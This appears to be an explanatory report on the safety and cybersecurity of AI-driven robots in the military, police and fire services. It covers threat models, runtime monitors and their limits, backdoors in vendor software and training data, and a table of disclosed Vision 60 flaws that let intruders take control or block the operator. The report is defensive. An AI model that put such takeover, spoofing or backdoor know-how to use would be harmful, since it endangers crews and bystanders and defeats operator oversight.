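# Cybersecurity as part of the safety of AI-driven robots in defense, policing and fire and rescue

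## The robots, their missions and the difference between safety and security

Soldiers, police officers and firefighters use robots in places where a person could be shot, burned, crushed or poisoned. The machines range from portable bomb disposal robots and small drones to ground vehicles that weigh more than a ton. Most receive commands by radio from a remote operator and run software that the maker can update. A growing number use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognize objects or choose a route. An outsider could interfere with the radio link, the software updates or the AI.

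For these robots, security means protection against deliberate interference, and safety means freedom from unacceptable physical harm, whatever the cause. The two overlap when an intruder can make a heavy machine move, stop it when a crew needs it, or falsify what it reports.

### The machines and their users

Bomb disposal is the oldest of these jobs. Police bomb squads have relied on ground robots since the 1980s, and many more squads adopted them in the early 2000s, according to robotics researcher Robin Murphy in *Police 'Robot Dogs' Raise Concerns as More Departments Adopt Them*, a 2025 Bloomberg News report in Governing. These robots usually run on wheels or tracks. Officers use one portable model, the PackBot, to inspect suspicious packages and talk with hostage-takers through its audio system.

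Four-legged robots do similar work and can also climb stairs. The best known is Spot, from the US company Boston Dynamics, which weighs 75 pounds (34 kilograms) and starts at around $100,000. Boston Dynamics says more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams (police units for armed standoffs) in the United States and Canada were using Spot in 2025. About 2,000 Spots were in use worldwide, most of them by industrial customers. Houston had three and the Massachusetts State Police had two. In 2024, a man in Hyannis, Massachusetts, took his mother hostage at knifepoint and fired at officers. Police sent Spot in to corner him, then used tear gas and seized him.

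Sixty teams is still a small share of North American policing. CJTTEC's *Quadruped Robots for Law Enforcement Applications*, a brief from a testing center linked to the US Justice Department, described police use of these robots as "not widespread" and gave high cost as the main reason.

Under a model called Drone as First Responder, drones often arrive before any officer does. A public safety agency keeps them in weatherproof pods on rooftops around its area. When a call comes in, a drone takes off by itself, flies the mission with little human help, then returns to its pod to recharge. *Autonomous Cybersecurity and AI Risk Management for Uncrewed Systems* (Sheh, Geappen and Harriss, 2024), which has two authors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses this model as its main example because the drone often connects to the agency's dispatch and mapping systems.

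Fire services mostly want a robot that can carry a hose where a crew should not go. In April 2019, the Paris Fire Brigade sent Colossus, a tracked robot from the French company Shark Robotics, into the burning Notre-Dame cathedral (IEEE Spectrum, *Paris Firefighters Used This Remote-Controlled Robot to Extinguish the Notre Dame Blaze*). Forty Colossus robots were in use in Ukraine by late 2025, according to Hadacek's *Milipol 2025* (2025). The Los Angeles Fire Department began using the Thermite RS3, the first robotic firefighting vehicle in the United States, in October 2020, and sent it to a fire on its first day in service. It can pump 2,500 gallons (about 9,500 liters) a minute, according to LAFD (2020), and at that first fire the crew used its dozer blade to clear debris from inside the building. The department still sees the robots' greatest value in keeping crews out of conditions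 that might not be survivable, according to Richard Diede in Firehouse's *Firefighting Robots* (2026).

South Korea and Ukraine have newer examples. Hyundai Motor Group gave four unmanned firefighting robots to South Korea's National Fire Agency in February 2026 and reported that two were already on live operations. The robots are built on a vehicle that the South Korean army first received in 2021, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fire in Underground Parking Lot Difficult for Firefighters to Access*. In Ukraine, the company Rovertech designed the 1.3-ton Zmiy Firefighter 2.0 with the State Emergency Service. It throws water up to 50 meters and can carry wounded people out, as Zoria reported in *Ukraine's new 1.3-ton robot firefighter shoots water up to 50 meters* (2026).

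Other fire robots only inspect places that are too dangerous for firefighters. The BBC's *Robo dog deployed in New York parking garage collapse* reports that the fire department pulled out all its firefighters and sent in a robot dog after a New York parking garage partly collapsed in April 2023. According to West Side Spirit's *FDNY Used Dalmatian Robo Dog, Drones to Gather Info*, the dog sent back video, drones followed it inside, and two days after the collapse it helped crews find the one person killed. In South Korea in 2026, about 210,000 unexploded lithium batteries kept firefighters out of a burned military store for nearly two weeks. Jhoo's (2026) *Nature-inspired 'vine robot' reaches where firefighters cannot after battery facility blaze* describes how a team from the research university KAIST inspected the inside with an inflatable "vine robot".

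These purchases are meant to reduce deaths like those of the 35 South Korean firefighters who died on hazardous duty between 2015 and 2024. Kim Yeon-sang, head of the country's National Fire Research Institute, attributes about 40 percent of deaths during operations to lack of oxygen, when firefighters become trapped and lost in dense smoke. In an interview for *Korea looks to AI, drones, robots to make firefighting safer* (Jung, 2026), Kim described a plan in which robots and drones enter first and AI analyzes what they find for the commander.

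The numbers are much larger in war. Ukrainian ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to Defense Ministry data that Farrell reported in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Most were supply runs through a zone near the front that Russian drones have closed to ordinary vehicles. The rest included casualty evacuations, mine laying and clearing, and attacks. Units earn points toward new equipment for each successful mission they log, so they have a reason to record every success. The total probably leaves out many runs in which the robot was lost.

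Attacks by robots alone remain rare and uncertain. In autumn 2026, Ukraine sent 28 armed ground robots to attack Russian lines without soldiers, and Russian drones defeated them, according to Axe (2026) in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*. The account rests on Russian sources (Defense Express, *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*).

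Russia also uses ground robots, but how many is uncertain. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, pointed out that Ukraine's claim for that year exceeds its General Staff's separate tally for the whole war since 2022, which stood at 3,213 on November 23. The two figures cannot be counts of the same thing. The United States is at an earlier stage of using ground robots. Croxton (2026), in *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots*, noted that many US models are more complicated than the ones Kyiv buys, which are cheap enough to lose. More complicated vehicles are harder to secure because they usually carry more software to protect.

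### From a command to a moving leg

To make a four-legged robot walk to a door, an officer pushes a control on the operator control unit, which is the tablet, console or ground station used to direct the robot. Spot's unit is a tablet that resembles a video game controller and shows live video from the robot's cameras. The unit turns the push into a digital message meaning "forward, at this speed" and sends it over a radio link such as Wi-Fi or a cellular network.

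The robot's main onboard computer receives the message. Middleware, the software that carries messages between a robot's programs (ROS 2 is a common example), passes it to the planner. To carry out the order, the planner works out the route, any detour around a chair and, on a legged machine, where each foot should land. It sends targets to the motor controllers, small dedicated computers that set the power going to each motor. The motors turn the hip and knee joints. Sensors then measure how the body has moved, and the software corrects the next step.

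A four-legged robot has to correct its balance 100 to 1,000 times a second, according to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026), a survey of 130 publications. That leaves one to ten milliseconds per correction, while a handheld controller works acceptably with a delay of 50 to 200 milliseconds. Balancing therefore has to happen on the robot, and the officer only tells it what to do. Sabouri also warns that a delay of 50 milliseconds can make a robot miss its footing on stairs. Because handheld control tolerates that much delay, the warning fits a delay inside the balancing loop better than one on the radio link.

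Sabouri divides the path into three zones (the operator, the communication link and the robot) and treats each crossing between them as a place where an attacker can intercept or alter messages. Authentication verifies that a command, device or person is genuine. Authentication at one layer does not automatically cover the next. For instance, the robot may confirm that a tablet belongs on its network and then accept any message that arrives over that network.

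The harm an intruder can do also depends on how far along the path they get. An intruder who controls the operator control unit can give any order the operator could, but the planner will still steer around obstacles if its maker built it to. Writing directly to the motor controllers bypasses the planner, along with any speed limit that exists only there. Researchers have disclosed flaws that let outsiders take control of some commercial robot models.

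Three further things join this path from outside:

- **Cloud services.** Some robots accept commands through a web browser, with video and orders passing through the manufacturer's servers. Many rooftop drone systems also depend on outside vendors and cloud-hosted software. The agency then relies on the security of companies whose computers it does not run.
- **Updates.** An update can replace the programs on the main computer or the firmware, the software built into the robot's own computers. Drones carry several of these: a main processor, often a graphics chip for machine vision, and smaller controllers for the motors, battery and radio. Sheh and colleagues observe that an agency's ordinary IT tools cannot manage most of them, although either a legitimate update or an intruder can change what they run.
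- **AI models.** AI can interpret camera images, choose a route or decide which object to follow. Developers have also begun to place language models at the start of the path, where they turn a spoken or typed instruction into robot actions. Updates that promise to adapt a robot's behavior often bring new AI components with them, and the vendor who deals with the customer may not know exactly what AI the product contains.

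### Remote operation, automation and autonomy

Many robots in these services work by remote operation, in which a person directs their movements through the operator control unit. Sheh and colleagues also distinguish automation from autonomy, two terms that people often use interchangeably. Automation means carrying out predefined instructions with only simple deviations when something unexpected happens, such as stopping at an obstacle. Autonomy means making decisions independently, using the machine's own sensing and computation. The line between the two is not sharp, and later in the paper Sheh and colleagues place automation at the most transparent end of a single scale.

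One robot can combine all of these. A pilot may steer a drone by hand while the drone uses satellite positioning and cameras to cancel out the wind, so that it seems to the pilot to be flying in still air. This makes the drone easier to fly, but it also hides the wind's effect from the pilot. In a strong headwind the drone may be close to its mechanical limits even though it is moving slowly over the ground, and a pilot who does not know this may order a maneuver it cannot survive. If the positioning signal fails or is false, the pilot has to take over suddenly, with little idea of what the software had been doing. A remotely operated robot can therefore still depend on sensors and software that its operator never sees.

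The firefighting robots are usually operated remotely. In a 2026 company profile, Shark Robotics described its machines as teleoperated and said it was still working on AI for autonomous navigation. Spot can run inspection rounds by itself, but police operators make the decisions in a standoff.

The kind of AI also affects how easily engineers can correct a robot and investigate its accidents. Sheh and colleagues compare two machines that catch a ball. One calculates the ball's path from the equations of physics, and the other has learned from watching many throws. If gravity changed, an engineer could correct one number in the first machine. Engineers would have to retrain the second because it has no such number, and they would have no sure way to tell whether any of its old behavior remained. They also can't easily see how the second kind of machine reaches its decisions, which makes it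 harder to work out after an accident whether a robot made an ordinary mistake or someone had tampered with it.

### Safety, security and compromise

NIST's general definition of cybersecurity covers preventing damage to computers and communications, protecting them and restoring them, so that they stay available, accurate and confidential and users can verify who sent what. It does not mention bodily harm. Safety engineers start from the harm and work back to its causes, which may be a worn part, a wet floor, a software error or an attack.

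A robot can therefore have either safety or security without the other. A walking robot that is well protected against hacking can still slip and fall on someone. An intruder who copies a drone's video has breached its security but may not have hurt anyone, although a suspect who watches the feed during a siege learns where the officers are.

A robot is compromised when someone unauthorized has altered or taken over its software, commands, sensor readings or AI model. Spoofing, which means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine, compromises a robot because it changes what the sensors report. Jamming overwhelms a signal with noise so that the receiver loses it. It does not compromise the robot, because it alters nothing inside it, but it is still deliberate interference and can leave a crew unable to use the robot.

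The harm a moving robot can do depends on its mass and speed. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so a 50-kilogram robot moving at 3 meters per second carries 225 joules. Sabouri compares this to a 15-kilogram weight dropped from 1.5 meters and considers it enough to cause severe injury. At 6 meters per second, the same robot would carry four times as much energy.

Designers usually give a machine a safe state, the condition it should enter when something goes wrong. Often that is a standstill, which suits a wheeled robot, but a legged robot that loses power in mid-stride falls over, and a drone that loses power drops. The right safe state also depends on the mission. Stopping is a reasonable response for a robot in an empty corridor but a poor one for a vehicle carrying a wounded soldier across open ground under drone attack.

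### Who might attack

Sheh and colleagues suggest settling three things before choosing any protection: what needs protecting, from whom, and what damage could follow. The potential attackers differ a good deal between a battlefield and a city.

An enemy force has the most skill and the strongest motive. It may want to stop a robot, turn it around, watch its video or locate its operator. It can also use physical force. Ukraine's tallies of Russian ground robots count machines hit, and an army that can destroy a vehicle with a cheap drone may see little reason to break into its software, unless one intrusion would disable many vehicles at once.

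Criminals who want money may use ransomware, which locks an organization's data or systems until it pays. They target anyone who seems likely to pay, so a small fire department can be a target even if it has no enemies. Activists may want publicity, and some intruders want only disruption. A suspect at the scene probably has few technical resources and little time, but the police may drive the robot to within arm's reach of the suspect, and the radio link runs through the suspect's own building.

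A vendor that supplies a robot's updates or runs its cloud service already has access without breaking in. Customers openly agree to some of this access. According to CJTTEC, Boston Dynamics reserves the right to shut down a Spot remotely if a police customer arms it. A shutdown under that contract would not count as a compromise, because the customer has authorized it. The same channel would be dangerous if it were controlled by a dishonest employee, an intruder at the company, or a government able to compel the company to act.

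Finally, an attacker may use a robot only to reach other systems on the agency's network. A rooftop drone connected to the dispatch system may be the least protected device on the network, and so the easiest way in. An agency can make this worse if it requires central management of every device but buys drones that its IT staff cannot manage, and then overlooks them. Sheh and colleagues recommend that the agency rewrite the rule, deliberately allow the drones and control the risk in other ways. Such an intrusion could harm people far from any robot, such as a caller waiting for an ambulance while dispatchers work without their computers.

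## Four views of what security owes to safety

Engineers, legislators and commanders mostly agree that an intruder could make a robot dangerous, but they disagree about the remedy. Their arguments fall into four groups. Under the integration view, nobody can show that a robot is safe without considering deliberate attack. Under the containment view, some attacks will succeed, so the robot should stay within safe limits even after a compromise. Under the supplier view, the most important factors are who makes the robot and who keeps control of it after the sale. Under the mission-need view, a security measure is justified only if its benefits outweigh the harm people suffer when it makes the robot unavailable. Several of the people quoted below hold more than one of these views.

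### The integration view

Makers of hazardous machinery often have to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the machine is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *Security-Informed Safety*, Netkachova and Bloomfield (2016) call such a case "incomplete and unconvincing" if it ignores security. They found that a significant part of a typical case has to change when it takes attackers into account. The maker has to show where components came from, how the machine will withstand attackers as they become more capable, and whether its safety barriers are independent of each other.

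This approach can also expose exaggerated threats. In 2013, the security researcher Hugo Teso claimed that an Android phone could hijack an airliner and demonstrated the attack on a flight simulator. Netkachova and Bloomfield argue that a proper safety case would have shown why the attack would not work on certified flight systems, because it would have required checking how closely the simulator matched them.

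Robot security researchers came to the same view by finding flaws. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches helped start the ROS 2 middleware before moving into security research, which the Spanish robot security company Alias Robotics partly funded. His *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) describes putting security first as "a prerequisite to ensure safe operations". A robot's code can meet every standard for safety-critical software and still correctly carry out an intruder's commands if the robot accepts them over a channel with no authentication.

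Many developers accept the argument without acting on it. In Mayoral-Vilches's survey of people who build robots with ROS, 73 percent thought they had not invested enough in protecting their robots, and only 26 percent said their organization had invested at all. The survey had 52 responses, probably from people already interested in security, so the true share that had invested may be even lower.

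The security company IOActive has tested robots since 2017. Its *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) says that a flaw in a web application leaks data, while a flaw in a robot "can harm the person standing next to it". The company's researchers had earlier cited the death of a woman at a factory in Alabama when an industrial robot restarted. Her death was an accident, but they argued that an attacker could cause the same movement on purpose.

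In 2026, IOActive and Alias Robotics reported 38 flaws in three consumer robots and rated 16 of them critical. One of the robots, a powered exoskeleton (a motorized frame that a person wears), accepted motor commands without authentication from up to 70 meters away. Its maker replied that it was not pursuing reports from outside security researchers. IOActive and Alias Robotics both sell robot security products or services, so they benefit when customers worry about security. Their findings are specific enough for others to check, but they concern consumer products and can't show how common such flaws are in police or fire robots.

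### Working back from the harm

Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, proposed that security analysts start with the losses nobody can accept and ask how the system's own structure allows them. Analysts often start instead by asking who the attackers are, what they want and how they might get in. Young and Leveson's method, STPA-Sec (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security), extends a safety method that engineers already used.

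The method depends on a broad definition of safety. Leveson (2020), in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, defines it as freedom from losses, which can include injury, damage and a failed mission. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. For an aircraft, the hazard is flying too close to a mountain rather than the mountain itself, because designers and pilots can keep the aircraft away but cannot remove the mountain.

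Leveson's main example is an aircraft whose automatic brakes fail to come on after landing because the brake computer wrongly registers the aircraft as still in the air. Wheels that turn too slowly as they slide on a wet runway could cause this error, and so could an attacker who sends the computer a false wheel speed. The analysis is the same in both cases until the last step, when the analyst adds the attacker's ways of causing the error to the accidental ones.

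The same steps apply to an imaginary hose robot that leads a fire crew into a burning warehouse. An operator outside can open and close the robot's water valve from the operator control unit.

1. The loss is that fire injures or kills a firefighter.
2. The hazard is that the water stops while the crew depends on it for protection.
3. The analyst draws the path of control. The operator's commands go through the control unit to the robot's computer, which moves the valve. Video and water pressure readings come back the other way.
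4. The analyst asks when a command could be unsafe. Leveson's method checks four possibilities: someone gives the command when they should not, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time, or keeps it up for the wrong length of time. Here the unsafe command is "close the valve" while the crew is still behind the spray.
5. The analyst lists everything that could cause that command, by accident or on purpose.

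| What goes wrong | By accident | By attack |
|---|---|---|
| False reading | A worn sensor reports a burst hose, so the computer shuts the valve | Someone sends the computer a false pressure reading |
| Misleading video | The picture freezes and the operator thinks the crew has left | Someone replaces the live picture with old footage |
| Wrong command | The operator presses the wrong control | An unauthorized device sends the command |
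| Lost radio link | Thick walls block the signal, and the robot shuts the valve as its safe state | Someone jams the signal, and the robot does the same |

The last row shows a design mistake that a search for intruders could miss. The robot's safe state closes the water valve when the link drops, so thick walls or jamming can cut off the water without anyone breaking into the robot. A valve that stays open when the link drops, with a second valve at the fire engine to shut off the supply by hand, would deal with both causes.

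Leveson makes the same point about Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program by making them spin too fast. A mechanical speed limiter would have protected the centrifuges from an operator's mistake as well as from the attack. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in AI-driven robots, gives an example closer to robotics. A lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can fail in the same way whether it is hit by an attacker's laser pulse or a stray reflection.

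Leveson goes further and argues that the same techniques can prevent both accidents and attacks. That is true of the valve but not of every remedy. A second pressure sensor would catch the worn one, but it would not help against an intruder who can alter both readings. Leveson also reports that the system-based approach has done better than traditional ones in all of the roughly one hundred comparisons so far. However, Leveson developed the approach and gives no details of those comparisons, so independent results would be more convincing.

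### Why accident records mislead

Safety engineers can learn from past accidents because similar ones keep happening. Blokland and Reniers (2020), in *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, point out that attackers keep inventing new methods, which makes past data a much weaker guide to future attacks. Blokland and Reniers suggest tools such as game theory, which models how attackers and defenders respond to each other.

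The difference matters most when a machine relies on backups. Suppose a robot has two separate channels for its stop command, and each fails once in 1,000 uses. The chance that both fail together is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. This multiplication is valid only if one failure doesn't make the other more likely.

Now suppose both channels run the same software, with the same security flaw. An attacker who knows the flaw can disable both at once. If *a* is the chance that someone exploits it during a given use, the chance of losing both channels becomes

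*a* + (1 − *a*) × 1/1,000,000.

If *a* is one in 10,000, the result is about 101 in a million, roughly a hundred times the original estimate. Adding a third channel with the same software would barely reduce it, because nearly all the risk comes from the shared flaw.

A shared defect can also defeat two channels by accident, and careful safety engineers allow for that. But they cannot treat *a* as a fixed rate for an attack. It may be almost zero through years of training exercises and almost one on the day an armed suspect's accomplice wants the robot to keep moving, so an average over all those uses would be a poor estimate for that day.

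*Safety Versus Security in Aviation* (Wipf, 2020) gives typical times for each phase of an emergency helicopter flight that relies on satellite navigation in poor visibility. Takeoff lasts about 10 seconds and landing about 30, and losing the signal is most critical in these phases. The cruise lasts 45 minutes and is the least critical. On those figures, a random fault has about a 1 percent chance of occurring during takeoff or landing, but an attacker with a jammer near the landing site can wait until the helicopter is landing.

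A shared flaw can also let an attacker reach robots that are far apart. In the consumer tests IOActive described, every lawnmower of one model had the same built-in password. Starting from one mower, the testers reached the maker's server and confirmed that they could command any of the 267 mowers connected to it. If a fire department's spare robot is the same model as its main one, the spare protects against a breakdown, but perhaps not against an attack like this.

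The risk can rise even if nobody changes the robot. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) cites data on 3,549 disclosed flaws and the attacks that used them. The median time from disclosure to a working attack fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. A certificate that describes a robot as it was when it went on sale may therefore soon be out of date, and Mayoral-Vilches argues that checking has to become continuous. The paper proposes defensive AI of the kind Alias Robotics builds, but its objection to one-time certificates does not depend on that remedy.

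### The containment view

Supporters of containment expect an intruder to get in somewhere, so they ask how much harm the intruder can do once inside. Leveson, whose method belongs to the integration view, agrees that intruders will get in, writing that it has proved "virtually impossible to keep people out of systems".

One safeguard is a runtime monitor, a separate, simpler program or circuit that checks each action and overrides unsafe ones. The main computer may run millions of lines of code and an AI model that nobody fully understands. The monitor might check only speed, tilt and distance to the nearest person, so engineers have a much better chance of getting it right. Another safeguard is verified software, whose developers have proved mathematically that it meets its specification. Such proofs take a lot of work, so developers usually reserve them for a small core that keeps the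 robot's other programs apart, so that an intruder who takes over the video program can't use it to reach the motors.

A physical limit works regardless of who controls the robot or how they gained access, so no one has to identify the attack first. The 50-kilogram robot described earlier has 225 joules of kinetic energy at 3 meters per second. If a limiter that the intruder cannot tamper with holds it to 1 meter per second, it has at most 25 joules.

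Feng and colleagues recommend runtime checks and hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands, chosen to suit the robot and its risks. They also count the ability to recover from a failure as a separate part of safety, since a robot usually cannot undo the effects of a physical action, such as a collision.

*Physical AI* (2026), another survey of AI-driven robots, warns that detecting an attack prevents harm only if someone or something can intervene in time. A robot moving at 3 meters per second covers 1.5 meters in half a second, so a monitor that takes that long to recognize an attack cannot protect a person standing 1 meter in front of the robot. The robot must also be physically able to carry out the monitor's commands, which a legged robot in mid-stride may not be.

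Containment has other limits. A monitor that reads the same falsified sensors as the main computer will allow the same dangerous movement, and one that shares a flaw with the main computer can fail along with it. A monitor that checks only motion also cannot block harm that involves no dangerous movement. For example, a compromised robot might walk through a smoky building at a safe speed and report that an occupied room is empty.

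Stopping a robot is the simplest way to contain it, but it can also help the attacker. Netkachova and Bloomfield found that many industrial systems stop when they detect a fault, which makes it relatively easy for an attacker to put them out of service. They conclude that such systems need resilience (the ability to recover and carry on) as well as safety. "Can a separate safety system contain a compromised robot?" covers how well monitors and verified software have done in tests.

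### The supplier view

The usual protections check whether an instruction came from the maker or an authorized user. A signed update, for example, carries a cryptographic proof of who issued it. These protections don't help if the maker sends a harmful instruction, or if a government forces it to, because the instruction would be genuine and pass every check.

That is the strongest argument for judging a robot by its supplier, and it has support from both US parties. In May 2025, sixteen members of Congress asked three federal agencies to investigate Unitree, a Chinese maker of low-cost four-legged and humanoid robots. The House Select Committee on China's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth, Secretary Lutnick, and Chairman Carr* (2025) describes remote access as perhaps the most urgent risk. It cites researchers who found an undocumented remote access service, on by default, that connected Unitree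 robots to servers in China. Anyone with the right key could watch a robot's video or get into its systems. The researchers counted 1,900 connected robots.

The legislators also worried about Chinese law, which can compel a company to cooperate with state security demands. According to the letter, US police forces, prisons and defense sites had already used Unitree robots, and one vendor planned to put 100 into a state prison system.

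Rival manufacturers make a related argument about testing. Jason Fiorillo, chief legal officer of Spot's maker, Boston Dynamics, told a House subcommittee that it can be "practically impossible to rule out tampering" if the manufacturer did it (*Testimony of Jason Fiorillo*, 2026). Failing to find a hidden function does not show that there is none. Even a perfect search would cover only the software installed that day, and the manufacturer could change it with the next update.

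Some extend the concern to the data used to train a robot's AI. Fenkell (2026) warned in *Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hearing Testimony* that US companies relying on Chinese training data could end up with deliberately corrupted data or backdoors (hidden ways to trigger behavior or gain access). Fenkell's employer, Scale AI, estimates that China holds about 90 percent of commercially available robotics data. If that is right, a robot built in the United States could still depend on a supplier its buyer has never heard of. Scale AI sells training data, so it would benefit if US companies stopped buying from China.

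Boston Dynamics has a similar interest. Fiorillo told Congress that the company's Spot robot dominated the market for research robots from 2020 to 2022, until cheaper Chinese models flooded it, and that US police were buying more Chinese robot dogs. Matthew Malchano, Boston Dynamics' vice president of software, said at the hearing where Fenkell spoke that AI now lets competitors achieve in 30 months what once took his company 30 years. Economic and security worries are hard to separate in this testimony. The argument may still be right, but the company's interest is a reason to look for evidence from people with no commercial stake.

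The evidence so far shows more clearly what a maker could do than what any maker intends. The researchers quoted in the letter to the agencies accepted that remote access services have many legitimate uses, but they called Unitree's a backdoor because it ran without the owners' knowledge. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, went further when he introduced a bill on foreign robots in June 2026, saying that robots made in China "contain backdoors that can be hijacked for espionage" (*Moolenaar, Obernolte, McClellan Introduce Legislation to Ban Dangerous Chinese Robots*, 2026). The finding about Unitree's products does not establish this for all robots made in China.

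A trusted maker does not guarantee a secure robot. IOActive's 2017 study found nearly 50 flaws in robots from makers that included Danish, Japanese and American companies as well as a Chinese one. Boston Dynamics' terms for armed Spots show that Chinese firms are not the only ones with the technical power to disable a customer's robot. Supporters of the supplier view would reply that a US company discloses that power in a contract and answers to US courts, and that testing the robot could not measure this difference in law and trust.

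### The mission-need view

Commanders and emergency crews have to act before anyone has settled these questions. If Ukrainian units withdrew their ground robots until every flaw was fixed, soldiers would have to make some of the supply runs near the front themselves. Fire commanders who did the same would have to send crews into more dangerous places. The fire officials cited earlier were explaining why they want robots, not arguing against security, but this argument follows from their reasons.

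The best-developed version of this view comes from Sheh and colleagues, security specialists of whom two are at NIST. They warn that a misapplied security measure can do more damage than having no measure at all. A control unit that logs out after five idle minutes, which is sensible in an office, could lock an officer out during a siege while the robot stands between a hostage and a gunman. An automatic update could restart a drone's computer just as a call comes in.

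Sheh and colleagues also consider what happens after an AI system makes a dangerous error. When a human driver crashes too often, the authorities can take away that person's license while everyone else keeps driving. Drones with the same AI in effect share a single driver, so the equivalent step would ground the whole fleet, which they do not consider a viable way to control the risk. They argue that an agency may reasonably accept a new and poorly understood risk for a while if doing so greatly reduces risk elsewhere, but that it should reconsider when a better-understood system can do the same job, even if switching is expensive.

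Cost also affects whether a robot is available. Diaz (2026), in *U.S. restrictions on Chinese drones are leaving police departments in the lurch*, reported that US restrictions raise costs for police forces that rely on Chinese drones and are short of money. A department that can't afford a replacement may have no drone at all. Its officers would then have to enter more buildings without first seeing inside, although its data would be safer from a foreign manufacturer.

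As an invented example, suppose that sending a crew instead of a robot causes one serious injury per 1,000 calls, and that a compromised robot seriously injures someone once per 100,000 calls. An agency that grounds its robots for 200 calls should then expect 0.2 more serious injuries from sending crews and 0.002 fewer from compromised robots, so grounding them causes 100 times as many injuries as it prevents.

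The figure for compromised robots is the weak point. Fire services can estimate the danger to crews from their own records, but there are hardly any records of attacks, and the danger from attackers could change overnight if someone found a flaw shared by the whole fleet. Mission need is therefore a good reason to keep using a robot despite an uncertain threat, but not to leave a known flaw open when a fix is available and the robot is in its garage.

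### Where the views agree and where they part

An agency can often follow all four views at once. It can buy from a maker it trusts, include attacks in the safety case, fit an independent speed limiter and write down who may override a security rule in an emergency. Published work already combines some of the views. Feng and colleagues want engineers to analyze safety and security together and to add hardware that blocks unsafe commands. Netkachova and Bloomfield make the integrity of the supply chain part of the safety case.

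The conflicts appear when money or time runs short, or when a measure that reduces one danger increases another. They come down to seven questions:

1. Can an intruder take over a robot's movement and also its stop command? If the operator can always stop the machine, a break-in is much less dangerous. If both commands depend on the same unprotected link, the case for a separate safety system is stronger.
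2. Can someone turn a robot's AI against its operator without breaking in? If a misleading sign or a spoken sentence is enough, neither a secure network nor a trusted maker will prevent it.
3. Do updates make a robot in service safer or more exposed? Supporters of integration want flaws fixed quickly. Critics of foreign suppliers see the update channel as a way in, and commanders do not want a robot to change or restart during an operation.
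4. Does autonomy protect a robot from jamming and false signals? A robot that can finish its task alone depends less on radio, but it depends more on sensors that an enemy can deceive.
5. Can a separate safety system contain a compromised robot? The containment view depends on how monitors and verified software perform against someone who is trying to defeat them.
6. What harm has compromise caused so far, and what could it cause? The mission-need view is strongest if serious harm is rare because attacks are difficult. It is much weaker if attackers have simply not tried yet.
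7. Should buyers judge a robot by its maker or by tests? The answer depends on whether testers can find what a maker has deliberately hidden, and on what police and fire departments would use if the law took their present robots away.

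## Can an intruder take over the robot's movement and its stop command?

Spanish researchers found that an intruder on the wireless network of the Vision 60, a robot that armed forces use, could steer the robot, trigger its emergency stop and keep the operator from regaining control. Another researcher gained full control of the computer that moves a humanoid robot made by Unitree. Most of these attacks work only from nearby or from inside the robot's own network, so the danger depends heavily on where the robot is working and who is around it.

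### The Vision 60

The US company Ghost Robotics makes the Vision 60, a rugged four-legged robot. The US Air Force sent one on a simulated mission in 2023, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, has published six flaws in the robot and its controller app, three in October 2025 in *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) and three in July 2026 in *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026). Each flaw has a severity score out of 10 and a CVE, a public catalog number for a disclosed security flaw.

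| CVE | What was unprotected | Access needed | What an intruder could do | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-41108 | Command link between tablet and robot | A route to the robot over Wi-Fi or 4G | Pose as the tablet and take full control | 9.2 |
| CVE-2025-41109 | Network and USB sockets on the robot's body | Physical contact, to attach a device | Read all the robot's data | 8.7 |
| CVE-2025-41110 | Login details inside the controller app | The app's login details and Wi-Fi range | Read all the data and take full control | 7.0 |
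| CVE-2026-12989 | Administration page and command interface | A connection to the robot's internal Wi-Fi | Watch the cameras, steer, manage the sensors, send stop and emergency stop commands | 8.7 |
| CVE-2026-12990 | Checks on who joins a session | A network connection and a modified app, while the operator is working | Watch live video and send some commands unnoticed | 7.7 |
| CVE-2026-12991 | Messages between operator and robot | A place on the local network | Disconnect the operator and block any return | 8.7 |

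The flaw in the command link has the highest score partly because it is the only one of the six that INCIBE rated as open to an attacker beyond the local network. The link had no encryption or authentication, and it used a version of MAVLink, a message format whose details are widely available. INCIBE thought this made an attack more likely.

INCIBE may have swapped the other two scores from 2025, which are 7.0 for the app and 8.7 for the sockets. It based the 7.0 on an attacker having physical access, which fits the sockets better. It also filed the 8.7 under built-in passwords, a better fit for the app.

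The July 2026 flaws are the most directly relevant to the stop command. An intruder who uses the open command interface can halt the robot mid-mission, but the operator may still be able to halt it too. The flaw that lets an intruder disconnect the operator is more dangerous, because a stop command sent from the disconnected tablet would not reach the robot. INCIBE does not mention any other way to stop the robot, such as a button on its body or a separate radio. Whether such a backup would work depends on how independent it is, which is covered in "Can a separate safety system contain a compromised robot?"

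The session flaw is quieter. The operator keeps control and sees nothing unusual, while someone else watches the same video.

Adrián Campazas Vega and Claudia Álvarez Aparicio helped find flaws in both sets. Missing authentication turned up in both their 2025 work on version 0.27.2 of the robot's software and their 2026 work on version 5.5.0 of the app, which suggests a problem in the design and not just in one careless release.

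### Has Ghost Robotics fixed the flaws?

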